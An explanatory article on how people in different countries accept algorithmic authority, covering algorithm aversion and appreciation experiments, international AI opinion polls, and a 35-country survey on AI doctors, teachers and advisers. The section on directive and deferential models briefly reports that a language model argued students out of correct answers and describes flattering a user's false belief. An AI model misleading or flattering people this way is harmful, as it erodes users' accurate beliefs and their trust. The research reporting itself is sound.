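# Cross-national differences in willingness to accept algorithmic authority

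## What algorithmic authority is and how its acceptance is measured

An algorithm has algorithmic authority when people treat its output as a reason to believe or do something without checking it themselves. A search engine has some, as does a chatbot whose medical advice a patient follows. People in different countries differ in how readily they say they would let an algorithm advise them, decide for them or fill a role such as doctor or judge. Pollsters and psychologists have tried to measure these differences, mostly with different instruments, and their rankings of countries often conflict. This matters in practice because a few companies now supply the same AI models to users in most of the world and have to decide how directive to make them.

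### Where the term comes from

Metaviews (2016) counts the American writer Clay Shirky among the first people to use the phrase "algorithmic authority", in 2009. He used it in an essay that grew out of a talk at Yale on journalism, according to *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, a reply on the law blog Madisonian. P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reproduces long excerpts from the essay. Shirky had in mind Wikipedia and Google's ranking of web pages, processes that draw something useful out of many unreliable sources "without any human standing beside the result" to vouch for it.

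Shirky describes algorithmic authority as developing in stages. First, a process combines material that nobody has vetted. People come to trust it because it often gives good results, but at this stage it is only a valuable tool. It gains authority when people notice that others in their group trust it too, so that the group accepts looking something up on Wikipedia as answering the question. Shirky placed most uses at the time near the "Good enough to settle a bar bet" end of a spectrum that runs up to evidence in a dissertation defence.

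A second Madisonian post, *Assessing Algorithmic Authority*, quotes the line from Shirky most relevant to comparing countries: "authority is a social agreement, not a culturally independent fact". If that is right, two societies can grant the same system very different amounts of authority without either being wrong about how well it works.

The definition at the head of this section is broader than Shirky's. It doesn't require a group, so one person who acts on unchecked output grants the algorithm some authority. It also covers systems that people didn't choose to consult, such as the newsfeeds that Metaviews contrasts with the visible, consensual authority Shirky describes. Chatbots fit both definitions, because their makers train them on enormous amounts of text of mixed quality and no editor reads the answer before the user does.

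A person can give an algorithm authority over a belief without giving it authority over an action, and vice versa. Someone who asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened and believes the answer has given it authority over a belief. A driver who leaves the motorway because the navigation app shows a turn has given the app authority over an action, though she may have no opinion on whether the side road is faster. A patient can also believe an app's diagnosis and do nothing about it. Library scholars have an older term for authority over belief, "cognitive authority". *Social Proof*, published by In the Library with the Lead Pipe, takes the term from a 1983 work by Wilson, who describes such an authority as someone who "knows something we do not know".

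### From attitude to delegation

Acceptance comes in degrees, and different studies measure different degrees under the same word, usually "trust". It helps to picture a ladder.

| Rung | What it means | Typical measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable attitude | Thinking well of AI in general | A poll question on whether AI will do more good than harm |
| Trust | Expecting a system to be right or to serve one's interests | A rating of confidence or reliability |
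| Reliance | Acting on what a system says | A change of answer after advice |
| Delegation | Handing a system a decision or a role | A choice, real or imagined, to let the system decide |

Overreliance is reliance on a system when it is wrong. For delegation, we also need to distinguish stated willingness from observed behavior. A person who says she would accept an AI judge has stated her willingness, but no one has observed how she would respond to one in practice.

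One measure of acceptance can be a poor guide to another, because people may rate an adviser as less accurate yet follow it just as often. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American psychology students discussed science and logic questions with a language model. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. In one experiment, the students never learned the correct answers, but those with the inaccurate model still rated it afterwards as wrong more often than students with an accurate model did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). On the fifth question, which the students had been unsure about, 89% of those with the inaccurate model adopted its answer, compared with 90% of those with the accurate model.

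In two studies reported in Himmelstein and Budescu's (2023) *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, people's stated preference for a human or algorithmic adviser also did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

Reliance and delegation differ in how much control a person keeps. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, presented this difference to British adults through an investment scenario. In one version, an adviser recommends an investment and the investor can refuse. In the other, the adviser decides and the money is automatically taken from the investor's bank account. Many people could welcome the recommendation but object to the automatic transfer, and a survey question about "using AI for investments" would not distinguish between the two.

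### Aversion and appreciation

The field's main terms come from two sets of American experiments. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania to play a business school's admissions officer. Participants forecast how well each student had later done, using admission test scores, interview quality, work experience and similar data. A statistical model built on the same data also made forecasts. Before the paid forecasts, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, a third group saw both sets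 side by side, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to ten dollars.

The model was far from perfect, but people's forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's in this task and nearly twice as much in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers. Participants who had seen the model at work were nevertheless less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better, yet as a group they tended to avoid it. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so participants' pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain it.

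Trust, as measured by confidence ratings, again differed from delegation. Participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Those who had seen it perform were about equally confident in both, but most of them bet on the human.

In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the reverse. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked for his weight. Each participant gave a first estimate, received advice and gave a final estimate. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound short of the truth. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both were true, since the algorithm did nothing but take an average.) The measure was the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person travels:

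$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds. The advice is 20 pounds higher. If she moves to 152, she has covered 9 of the 20 pounds, and her weight of advice is 9/20 = 0.45. If she moves only to 149, it is 6/20 = 0.30. Zero means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it outright. (Logg and colleagues reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. When the first guess happens to equal the advice, the formula has no value.)

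Those two results are also the averages in the experiment, 0.45 for advice labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 for the same number labeled as coming from a person. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of song rankings and even in guesses about who would find whom attractive. A group of 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected aversion to the algorithm.

People can show appreciation in this sense and still take too little advice. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates. That should have been reason enough for participants to drop their own guesses entirely, but they gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.34.

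The findings on "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than those names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err, but their participants who had seen no errors tended to favour the model or be indifferent. Later writers often cited the paper as evidence of a general distrust, which Dietvorst and colleagues never claimed to show. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without any record of past performance, 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another person and 66% bet on it over themselves. The difference suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a preference for one's own opinion. Seeing errors also matters, and it seems to reduce reliance on chatbots too. Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and fell only when participants learned that the adviser had been wrong.

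The choice of measure also makes findings harder to interpret. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point to two lines of research in which feedback on accuracy has opposite effects. One asked people which forecast they preferred, and the other measured how far they moved towards advice. They say this difference may explain the opposite effects.

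Recent work gives little support to the idea that people are averse to algorithms by default. In the first of three experiments by Schaap and colleagues, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. The researchers varied, separately for each adviser, the expected profit (3% or 21%) and whether the investor kept the final say. On a scale from 1 ("definitely the expert") to 7 ("definitely the algorithm"), the average answer was 3.75, which was not statistically different from the midpoint of 4. Across all three experiments, with 841 participants, profit and control explained much of what earlier writers had attributed to a dislike of machines, though their relative importance differed between investing and dating. Because the choices were imaginary, the experiments measured only people's stated willingness to use an algorithm.

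Pooled results point to a small average aversion to AI, with a lot of variation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a mean aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends on context, changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. According to MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task, such as forecasting a product's sales, didn't need tailoring to the individual. Jackson Lu, a co-author, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI when either condition is missing. Many people would want such tailoring in medicine and the law, which much of the cross-national polling covers.

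Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) lists several current definitions of algorithm aversion, including rejecting an algorithm after seeing it perform, refusing a superior but imperfect one, and giving identical advice less weight because it came from a computer. A person can do any one of these without doing the others.

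### Directive and deferential models

The founding experiments used advisers that produced only a number. A chatbot can answer in more ways when, for example, a user says her parents are getting old and asks whether to accept a job in another city that pays 20% more.

A directive model tells the user what to think or do. It might reply: "Take the job. The higher salary will build up over your career and will easily pay for regular visits home. Accept this week, and ask for help with the moving costs."

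A deferential model gives the user information and options but leaves the judgement to them. To the same question it might reply: "The job would raise your income now and probably later. Staying would keep you close if your parents' health changes. You could also ask about remote work or a later start. How much help do they need now, and how would you feel about being a flight away?"

A model can defer to a user without agreeing with everything she says. If the user adds that the move would cost her nothing because employers always pay for removals, a deferential model should still tell her that many don't, because going along with her would be flattery. Deferring also differs from staying silent, though silence has been easier to study. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people personal finance decisions with an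 AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves knowledgeable more likely to accept the advice they did get, but tended to have the opposite effect on people who rated their own expertise low.

That result matters when choosing a model's default behavior, which is what it does when the user has expressed no preference. One default can suit some users and put off others in the same country. Designing AI systems to serve people with different values and preferences is called pluralistic alignment, which comes in Overton, steerable and distributional forms.

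A model that converses can also persuade people in ways that a number on a screen can't. When Jones and colleagues had a model argue against answers that students held confidently and correctly, 42% of students gave in after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message stating the wrong answer. In another of their experiments, language models persuaded people in 83% of trials and human advisers did so in 65%. This result is not algorithm appreciation as defined above, because the advice differed as well as the adviser, with the models' messages about four times as long. Weight-of-advice figures from the older experiments may therefore understate how far people will follow a fluent chatbot.

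### Whose behaviour the founding studies measured

Most of the participants in the founding studies were American. Dietvorst and colleagues recruited at the University of Pennsylvania and on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks whose workers live mostly in the United States. Logg and colleagues used the same marketplace, students at a West Coast university, and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate than those of lay people given the same algorithmic advice. The gap between 0.45 and 0.30 comes from one mostly American sample, and the experiments don't show whether it would be wider, narrower or reversed in Lagos or Osaka. Attitude polls cover those places, but they use rating scales, so response styles, the habits of agreeing or picking extremes whatever the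 question, affect their results. Weight of advice avoids this problem because it is calculated from two estimates in pounds, but it only works for questions whose answer is a number.

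## What global opinion polls show about trust in AI

Pew, Gallup and Ipsos published large international surveys on AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. Pew found that worry was more common than excitement in most countries, Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries, and Ipsos found excitement and nervousness almost level. Much of this difference is probably due to the questions they asked. Their findings on which countries worry most are more consistent, with some exceptions. Nearly all the questions measure attitude or trust, the lower rungs of the ladder in the previous section, and only a few come close to measuring acceptance of AI's authority.

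### The main surveys

Ipsos, a market research company, has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) summarises the latest round, which covered 32 countries. Participants say whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". A separate statement covers excitement, and Ipsos reports that many people agree with both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, gives fuller figures for the 2025 round.

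*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the newest survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Respondents chose whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports the overall results as medians, meaning the figure for the middle country when all 37 are ranked.

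Gallup's survey, with funding and research support from a partnership with Microsoft, will eventually cover about 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports on the first 37, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) gives the counts of countries. Gallup asked separate yes/no questions about emotions such as happiness, sadness and worry.

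The fourth large study, a year older, is an online survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. It included questions about using and trusting AI at work.

| Survey | Sample | Form of the answer | Overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, March to April 2025 | Agreement with separate statements | 53% excited, 52% nervous; 59% see more benefits than drawbacks |
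| Ipsos 2026 | 32 countries | Agreement with separate statements | Excitement and nervousness almost equal |
| Pew 2026 | Over 50,000 people in 37 countries, February to June 2026 | One choice out of three | Median of 37% more concerned, 41% equally concerned and excited |
| Gallup 2026 | 37 countries so far | Yes or no to each emotion | More positive than negative feelings in 34 countries |
| Melbourne and KPMG 2025 | 48,340 people in 47 countries | Questions on trust and use at work | 53% of employees trust AI for work |

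### How the question changes the answer

In November and December 2025, before its survey began, Gallup tested draft questions in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). One draft asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants found the question engaging but objected to having to choose. A woman in India put herself at "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but worried about jobs in his country and feared that AI might kill us. A British participant was less worried about their own future than about other people's jobs, especially those of people starting their careers.

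Gallup asked about each emotion separately instead of forcing a choice. It could record both a positive feeling and worry for the Indian woman, and Ipsos could count her as both excited and nervous. Pew would have to put her in a single group, and she might well choose the middle one. So Pew can correctly find that few people are mainly excited while Gallup correctly finds that positive feelings are common.

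When Gallup asked interview participants what AI meant to them, they mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use for predictions. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. A person who tells a pollster that she trusts AI may therefore be thinking of the assistant that helps with her emails, so her answer is weak evidence of how she would react if a system that scores loan applications turned her down.

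An abstract definition of AI confused participants, so Gallup settled on one that lists common uses and names particular tools, with examples that vary by country. This makes the question easier to understand, but people in two countries may now have different products in mind. Lau and Nugroho say that Gallup will watch whether the definition produces comparable answers. (Forty-eight interviews can reveal that a question confuses people. They can't tell us how many people it would confuse in each country.)

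Gallup asks the attitude questions only of people who have heard of AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 81% across the 37 countries had heard of AI tools. Where awareness is low, the people who answer are probably younger and better educated than the general population, and others may not share their optimism.

American polls suggest how much question format matters. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples of adults. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% more harm. Quinnipiac's positive share was almost four times as large as Pew's, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in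 all five surveys. Comparing countries within one survey is therefore much safer than comparing one pollster's figure for India with another's for Canada.

Changes over time within a single survey also deserve some confidence. Ipsos found that the share of people whom AI made nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52% in the same period. The countries in the Ipsos survey change from year to year, but two such different questions are unlikely to have produced such similar jumps by accident. Neither figure has moved far since. Ipsos found 52% of people nervous in 2025, and Pew found 52% of Americans mainly concerned in June 2026.

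### The worried West and its exceptions

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI and to feel excited about it, while nervousness was more common in Europe and North America. Lippert reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful, a pattern it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist behind the report, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry, though he had not yet seen results for France or Germany.

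Another poll, by the research company Public First in June 2026, had similar results. Respondents in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of views on whether AI would improve society, according to GZERO Media (2026).

Pew's question about jobs produced some of the widest gaps. In South Korea and Australia, 76% of people expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, as did 71% in the United States, compared with a median of 46%. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more. TechSpot notes that in Thailand and the Philippines more people were unsure than expected job losses, so a low share expecting losses doesn't always mean that people are optimistic.

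A country's wealth does not always predict how concerned its people are about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries in the first half of 2025, found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited. Brazil is a middle-income country, yet its people were about as concerned as Americans. In South Korea, which is rich, only 16% were mainly concerned, the lowest share in the survey. The share in India was 19%, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports.

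Other rich countries also depart from the pattern. In the Ipsos data, people in Singapore were more excited than nervous about AI, as they were in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. In Israel, more people told Pew in 2026 that they were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Some poorer countries are exceptions too. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones in only three of Gallup's 37 countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggests that where stress and worry are already high, they may affect how people react to AI, though he says Gallup's data can't separate the two.

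South Korea also shows why a single score for "optimism" can mislead. In 2025, South Koreans were the least likely to be mainly worried about AI in daily life, but in 2026 they were among the most likely to expect it to destroy jobs. Surveys conflict even on jobs. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 more than 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. It seems unlikely that opinion swung so far in about a year. The samples may differ, and so may the effects of the questions, since one survey made people choose between creating and eliminating jobs, while Pew asked about a twenty-year period and let people say they weren't sure.

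### Who answers the polls

Samples matter most in the countries that appear most enthusiastic about AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, and their trust in it was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees used it regularly and 40% to 48% trusted it.

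Online surveys miss people who can't get online. Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated, and that AI use measured across whole populations rises with a country's income per head, the reverse of the survey's pattern. Gillespie and her colleagues found that the differences between countries held after they allowed for age and education. That partly addresses the problem, but a graduate in Lagos who joins online surveys may still differ from one who doesn't.

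Roser left out polls of online panels that anyone can join, and gives an example of how misleading they can be. One such poll suggested that a fifth of American adults under 30 considered the Holocaust a myth. The figure was only 3% when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

Bad sampling alone can't explain why people in the West appear more worried about AI, because Pew found much the same pattern with different methods. For its 2025 survey, it interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, among other countries, and by telephone in most of Europe. But only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Some of the calm in poorer countries may therefore reflect unfamiliarity, and it may not last. Between 2024 and 2025, Ipsos recorded a rise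 of 14 percentage points in Indian nervousness about AI, the largest of any country, while excitement rose by only two.

Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, links high awareness of AI in rich countries to their fears about jobs. Within countries, though, the people most exposed to AI tend to be less worried about it. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited, and in 18 of the 25 countries older adults were more worried than younger ones. Gallup also found that frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried less. Countries with more exposure to AI can still be more worried overall because they differ in other ways, including their politics (some researchers connect democracy with lower trust in AI). Jobs are an exception to the age pattern in some countries. In 2026, adults under 35 in Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden,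 Indonesia, India and Malaysia were more afraid of job losses than older adults were.

### Trusting AI and trusting those who regulate it

Several surveys ask whether people trust a government to regulate AI, and news reports sometimes shorten this to "trust in AI". But a person who doesn't trust AI at all might trust her government to regulate it strictly.

In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. Americans were split, with 44% trusting and 47% distrusting. When Ipsos asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, only 31% of Americans agreed, the lowest share in its survey. The average was 54%, and Singapore was highest at 81%. The difference in wording could explain part of the gap between 44% and 31%, since an American who trusts the courts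 or her state's legislature might say that she trusts her country but not the government.

Answers to these questions depend heavily on politics. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, a gap of 18 points. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of only seven points. Pew also found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI tend to trust their country more to regulate it. The two attitudes are therefore related, but it would be unwise to use one as a measure of the other.

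The same goes for trust in foreign powers. A median of 53% across the 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI in 2025, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. In 2026 Pew reported on seven middle-income countries where China came first, with a median of 43%, ahead of the United States at 35% and the EU at 34%. The groups of countries differ, so the figures don't show a trend. Fagan connects China's lead to its improving image in many middle-income countries over the previous year, which has little to do with people's willingness to follow an AI's advice. Trust doesn't simply follow technical strength either. Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, reports a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, which found that most saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability but that China trailed on trust.

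### Questions that come closer to authority

Ipsos asks people whether they agree that they trust AI not to discriminate or show bias against any group, and whether they agree with the same statement about people. In 2024, 54% agreed about AI and 45% about people. Unlike most attitude questions, this pair makes it possible to partly correct for some respondents' habit of agreeing with statements, because those respondents will tend to agree with both.

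In 2025, however, 55% agreed with each statement. Trust in human fairness had risen ten points within a year, which is strange and may reflect a change in the sample or in how Ipsos asked the question. AI's earlier nine-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the public thinks AI is fairer than people. Someone can also believe that a system is unbiased without accepting its verdict. She could think, for example, that an AI judge would treat every defendant alike and still want a human to hear her own case.

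Gallup asked whether people trust AI to provide accurate information, which is close to what the previous section called authority over a belief. It didn't measure whether people check the information before they use it. Some people who felt positive about AI said they didn't trust its results, even though these two attitudes are next to each other on the ladder. Diego-Rosell told Gault that trust can also mean believing that AI is safe, fair, protective of privacy or likely to serve one's interests, none of which Gallup measured. Ipsos touched on the last of these in 2026, when 46% of people said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers.

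The Melbourne and KPMG survey goes further because it asked people about relying on AI output to inform decisions, but their answers are self-reported and may not match what they do. A manager who says she relies on AI might ask it for a list of options and then do what she had already planned, while a colleague who denies relying on it might accept its summary of a contract without opening the contract.

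The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asks about decisions more directly in its Global Dialogues, a repeated international survey in which respondents compare AI's decisions with those of elected representatives. This comparison addresses authority, but the answers depend on how respondents view their politicians. Someone may prefer AI because she thinks it wise or because she thinks her parliament corrupt, and she might not prefer it to a judge she respects.

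General attitudes toward AI are a weak guide to whether people would follow its instructions. The United States is one of the few countries in Gallup's survey with more negative than positive feelings about AI, yet it is also among the wealthy countries where many people use it every day. A Canadian who worries about AI may still follow a chatbot's advice about a rash, while an Indonesian may be enthusiastic about AI but refuse to let software decide whether he gets a loan. To find out whether people would let AI make a decision, pollsters have to specify the decision and who would otherwise make it, as one survey in 35 countries did for doctors, teachers and advisers.

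## A 35-country survey on giving AI the role of doctor, teacher or adviser

In July and August 2023, the Ithra cultural centre in Saudi Arabia and the research company PSB Insights asked 35,018 internet users in 35 countries whether they would let AI take on four roles. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of the 30,994 who completed at least half of the survey. About three quarters of respondents would use an AI companion, while slightly under half would accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor. For each role, willingness was at least 38 percentage points higher in the most willing country than in the least willing.

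### What people agreed to

Respondents could strongly disagree, somewhat disagree, somewhat agree or strongly agree with each of four statements, with no middle option. Yankouskaya and colleagues counted both kinds of agreement as willingness, so someone who leaned slightly towards yes counted as much as someone who strongly agreed.

| Role | Statement | Average across countries | Lowest and highest country |
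| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companion | Would use "an AI generated companion to support me in day-to-day tasks" | 75.7% | 50.8% and 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Would use an AI service such as a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge" | 60.6% | 33.0% and 85.9% |
| Teacher | "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 49.8% | 24.9% and 77.4% |
| Doctor | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 45.3% | 25.6% and 71.3% |

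The averages give each country equal weight, whatever its population.

Two of the role names sound more serious than the survey statements they stand for. A person could accept the "companion" because she wants help with her calendar. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that people probably read this item in different ways, from practical help to intimacy, and that this may have inflated the figure. The mental-health statement describes a chat about a minor problem, after which a person can ignore everything the chatbot said. mHealthSpot's *Millions willing to trust AI with therapy, teaching their children* nevertheless describes the result as 61% of people being willing to use AI for therapy, which is a much bigger step than having such a chat.

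The doctor and teacher statements come closer to delegation, because in both the respondent lets the AI do a job in which people normally defer to a professional. But a patient could still check the AI's diagnosis with a human doctor before taking any medicine. The doctor statement also doesn't specify whether a human doctor is available, so someone who lives three hours by bus from the nearest clinic and someone with a good family doctor nearby are in effect answering different questions. Some people may also have taken "AI generated doctor" to mean an avatar on a screen with a medical team behind it. Respondents left at most 5.2% of answers blank on any question, so many childless adults presumably answered the teacher question about an imaginary child.

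In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), 289 American adults who had used AI considered tasks from nine areas of life, such as booking travel or getting suggestions about what might be causing their symptoms. Answering in their own words, many favoured letting an AI agent do much of the work while a person kept the final decision. Someone with that preference could agree or disagree with the doctor statement, depending on whether they pictured a human approving the diagnosis.

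The four roles ranked in the same order under every statistical method that Yankouskaya and colleagues tried. But the statements differed in how much people would give up as well as in the role, and the two that involved giving up the least got the most agreement. The ranking therefore doesn't show that people trust AI more with their feelings than with their bodies. Wheeler and colleagues found that mental health was among the areas Americans were less willing to automate, along with physical health and professional work. Their mental-health tasks included support in emotional distress, which goes well beyond talking through a minor problem.

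### Which people were more willing

Trust in online information predicted willingness better than any other factor the researchers examined. With the other measured factors held equal, a person whose trust is one standard deviation below average has a 30.4% chance of accepting an AI doctor, compared with 54.5% for a person one standard deviation above. Across the same range of trust, the chance rises from 38.2% to 61.6% for an AI teacher and from 56.7% to 76.8% for an AI mental-health adviser. The rise is smaller for an AI companion, from 82.0% to 90.8%, because willingness was already high.

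Yankouskaya and colleagues contradict themselves about how they scored this question. They write that answers ran from 1 for complete distrust to 5 for complete trust, but also that higher scores mean less trust. If the second description were right and nobody had reversed the scores before the analysis, the main finding would flip, and people who distrust online information would be the more willing ones. The error is probably only in the text, because the reported direction is the plausible one. Other researchers could check this, since the data and code are public.

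Even with the scoring settled, the trust question is about online information in general and doesn't mention AI. A single survey also can't show that trust causes willingness, because good experiences with search engines and chatbots might produce both.

Women were less willing than men to accept AI in every role. The modelled chance of accepting an AI doctor was 49.3% for a man and 34.8% for an otherwise similar woman. The gap was almost as large for the teacher (13.7 points) but only 7.7 points for the mental-health adviser and 4.3 for the companion. Its size was similar among people with high and low trust in online information, so lower trust among women can't explain it. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that women may see more risk in handing matters of health and care to AI, which would fit the larger gaps for the doctor and the teacher, but they did not measure perceived risk.

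The chance of accepting an AI companion differed by only 0.2 points between lonelier and less lonely people, although the researchers had expected loneliness to be the main reason for wanting one. The question's wording may explain this, because it described help with day-to-day tasks, which lonely people have no special reason to want. More anxious people were about six points more willing to accept an AI teacher or mental-health adviser, and people who were more optimistic about their own future were 5 to 11 points more willing to accept AI, depending on the role. In a simpler model of average effects, only trust, optimism and gender still made a clear difference.

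### Which countries were more willing

Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China ranked near the top in willingness to give AI these roles, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom near the bottom, and Mexico, Brazil and South Korea in between. mHealthSpot reports British figures of 25% for both the doctor and teacher roles, at or near the lowest in the survey.

Some of the differences between countries could arise because their people differ in traits such as optimism and trust in online information. Yankouskaya and colleagues calculated how willing a man with average trust, optimism, anxiety and other traits would be to accept AI in each country. The highest and lowest countries still differed by nearly 30 points, slightly more than the difference that trust made to accepting an AI doctor. Personal traits accounted for about 28% of the variation between countries. The researchers suggest explanations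 for the rest, including scarce doctors and the strictness of social norms, but they tested none of them because their model contained no information about the countries themselves. They also acknowledge that the survey's design and weighting did not suit comparisons between countries.

Response style is a more serious problem for comparing countries than for comparing roles. All four statements count agreement as willingness to delegate, so a habit of agreeing raises the figures for every role. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that people's four answers were closely correlated and interpret this as a general readiness to delegate, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern. If that habit is more common in Egypt than in France, some of the gap between the two countries has nothing to do with AI, and without a reverse-worded statement nobody can work out how much.

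The online sample probably also widens the gap. Yankouskaya and colleagues concede that it may inflate willingness. The distortion is likely larger in India or Egypt than in Sweden, where almost everyone is online.

Egypt's position is also odd because in 2026 it was one of only three countries where Gallup found more negative than positive feelings about AI. The two surveys are three years apart and reached different people, so opinion may have become more negative or the samples may not be comparable. Or Egyptians may dislike the prospect of AI but still be willing to accept an AI doctor, perhaps because seeing a human one is slow or expensive. In that case, their willingness would reflect the state of Egyptian clinics more than the authority they grant to algorithms.

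The age of the data also matters, because people answered in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when an AI diagnosis was hypothetical for most of them. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm EY, 26% of people in 23 markets said they had described symptoms to an AI and asked what might be wrong, up from 19% a year earlier. If the 2023 survey were repeated, many respondents could answer from experience, but it's hard to guess whether answers would then differ less between countries.

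### Letting AI agents act

Newer surveys are mostly about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and paying for a flight. The survey just mentioned, reported in EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), covered 18,152 people. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. For a range of situations, respondents also chose between AI that acts by itself, AI as an assistant and no AI.

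| Situation | AI acts by itself | AI as an assistant | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redeeming discounts | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Sorting out a billing problem | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Home security | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Navigating a vehicle | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| Investment decisions | 14% | 53% | 33% |

Using AI as an assistant was the most popular choice in all five cases, and support for letting AI act alone was lowest for investments, where a mistake could cost the most. Not many people seem to want fewer decisions to make, either. When asked what they expected to gain from companies' use of AI, 57% chose faster service and only 25% chose having fewer decisions to make.

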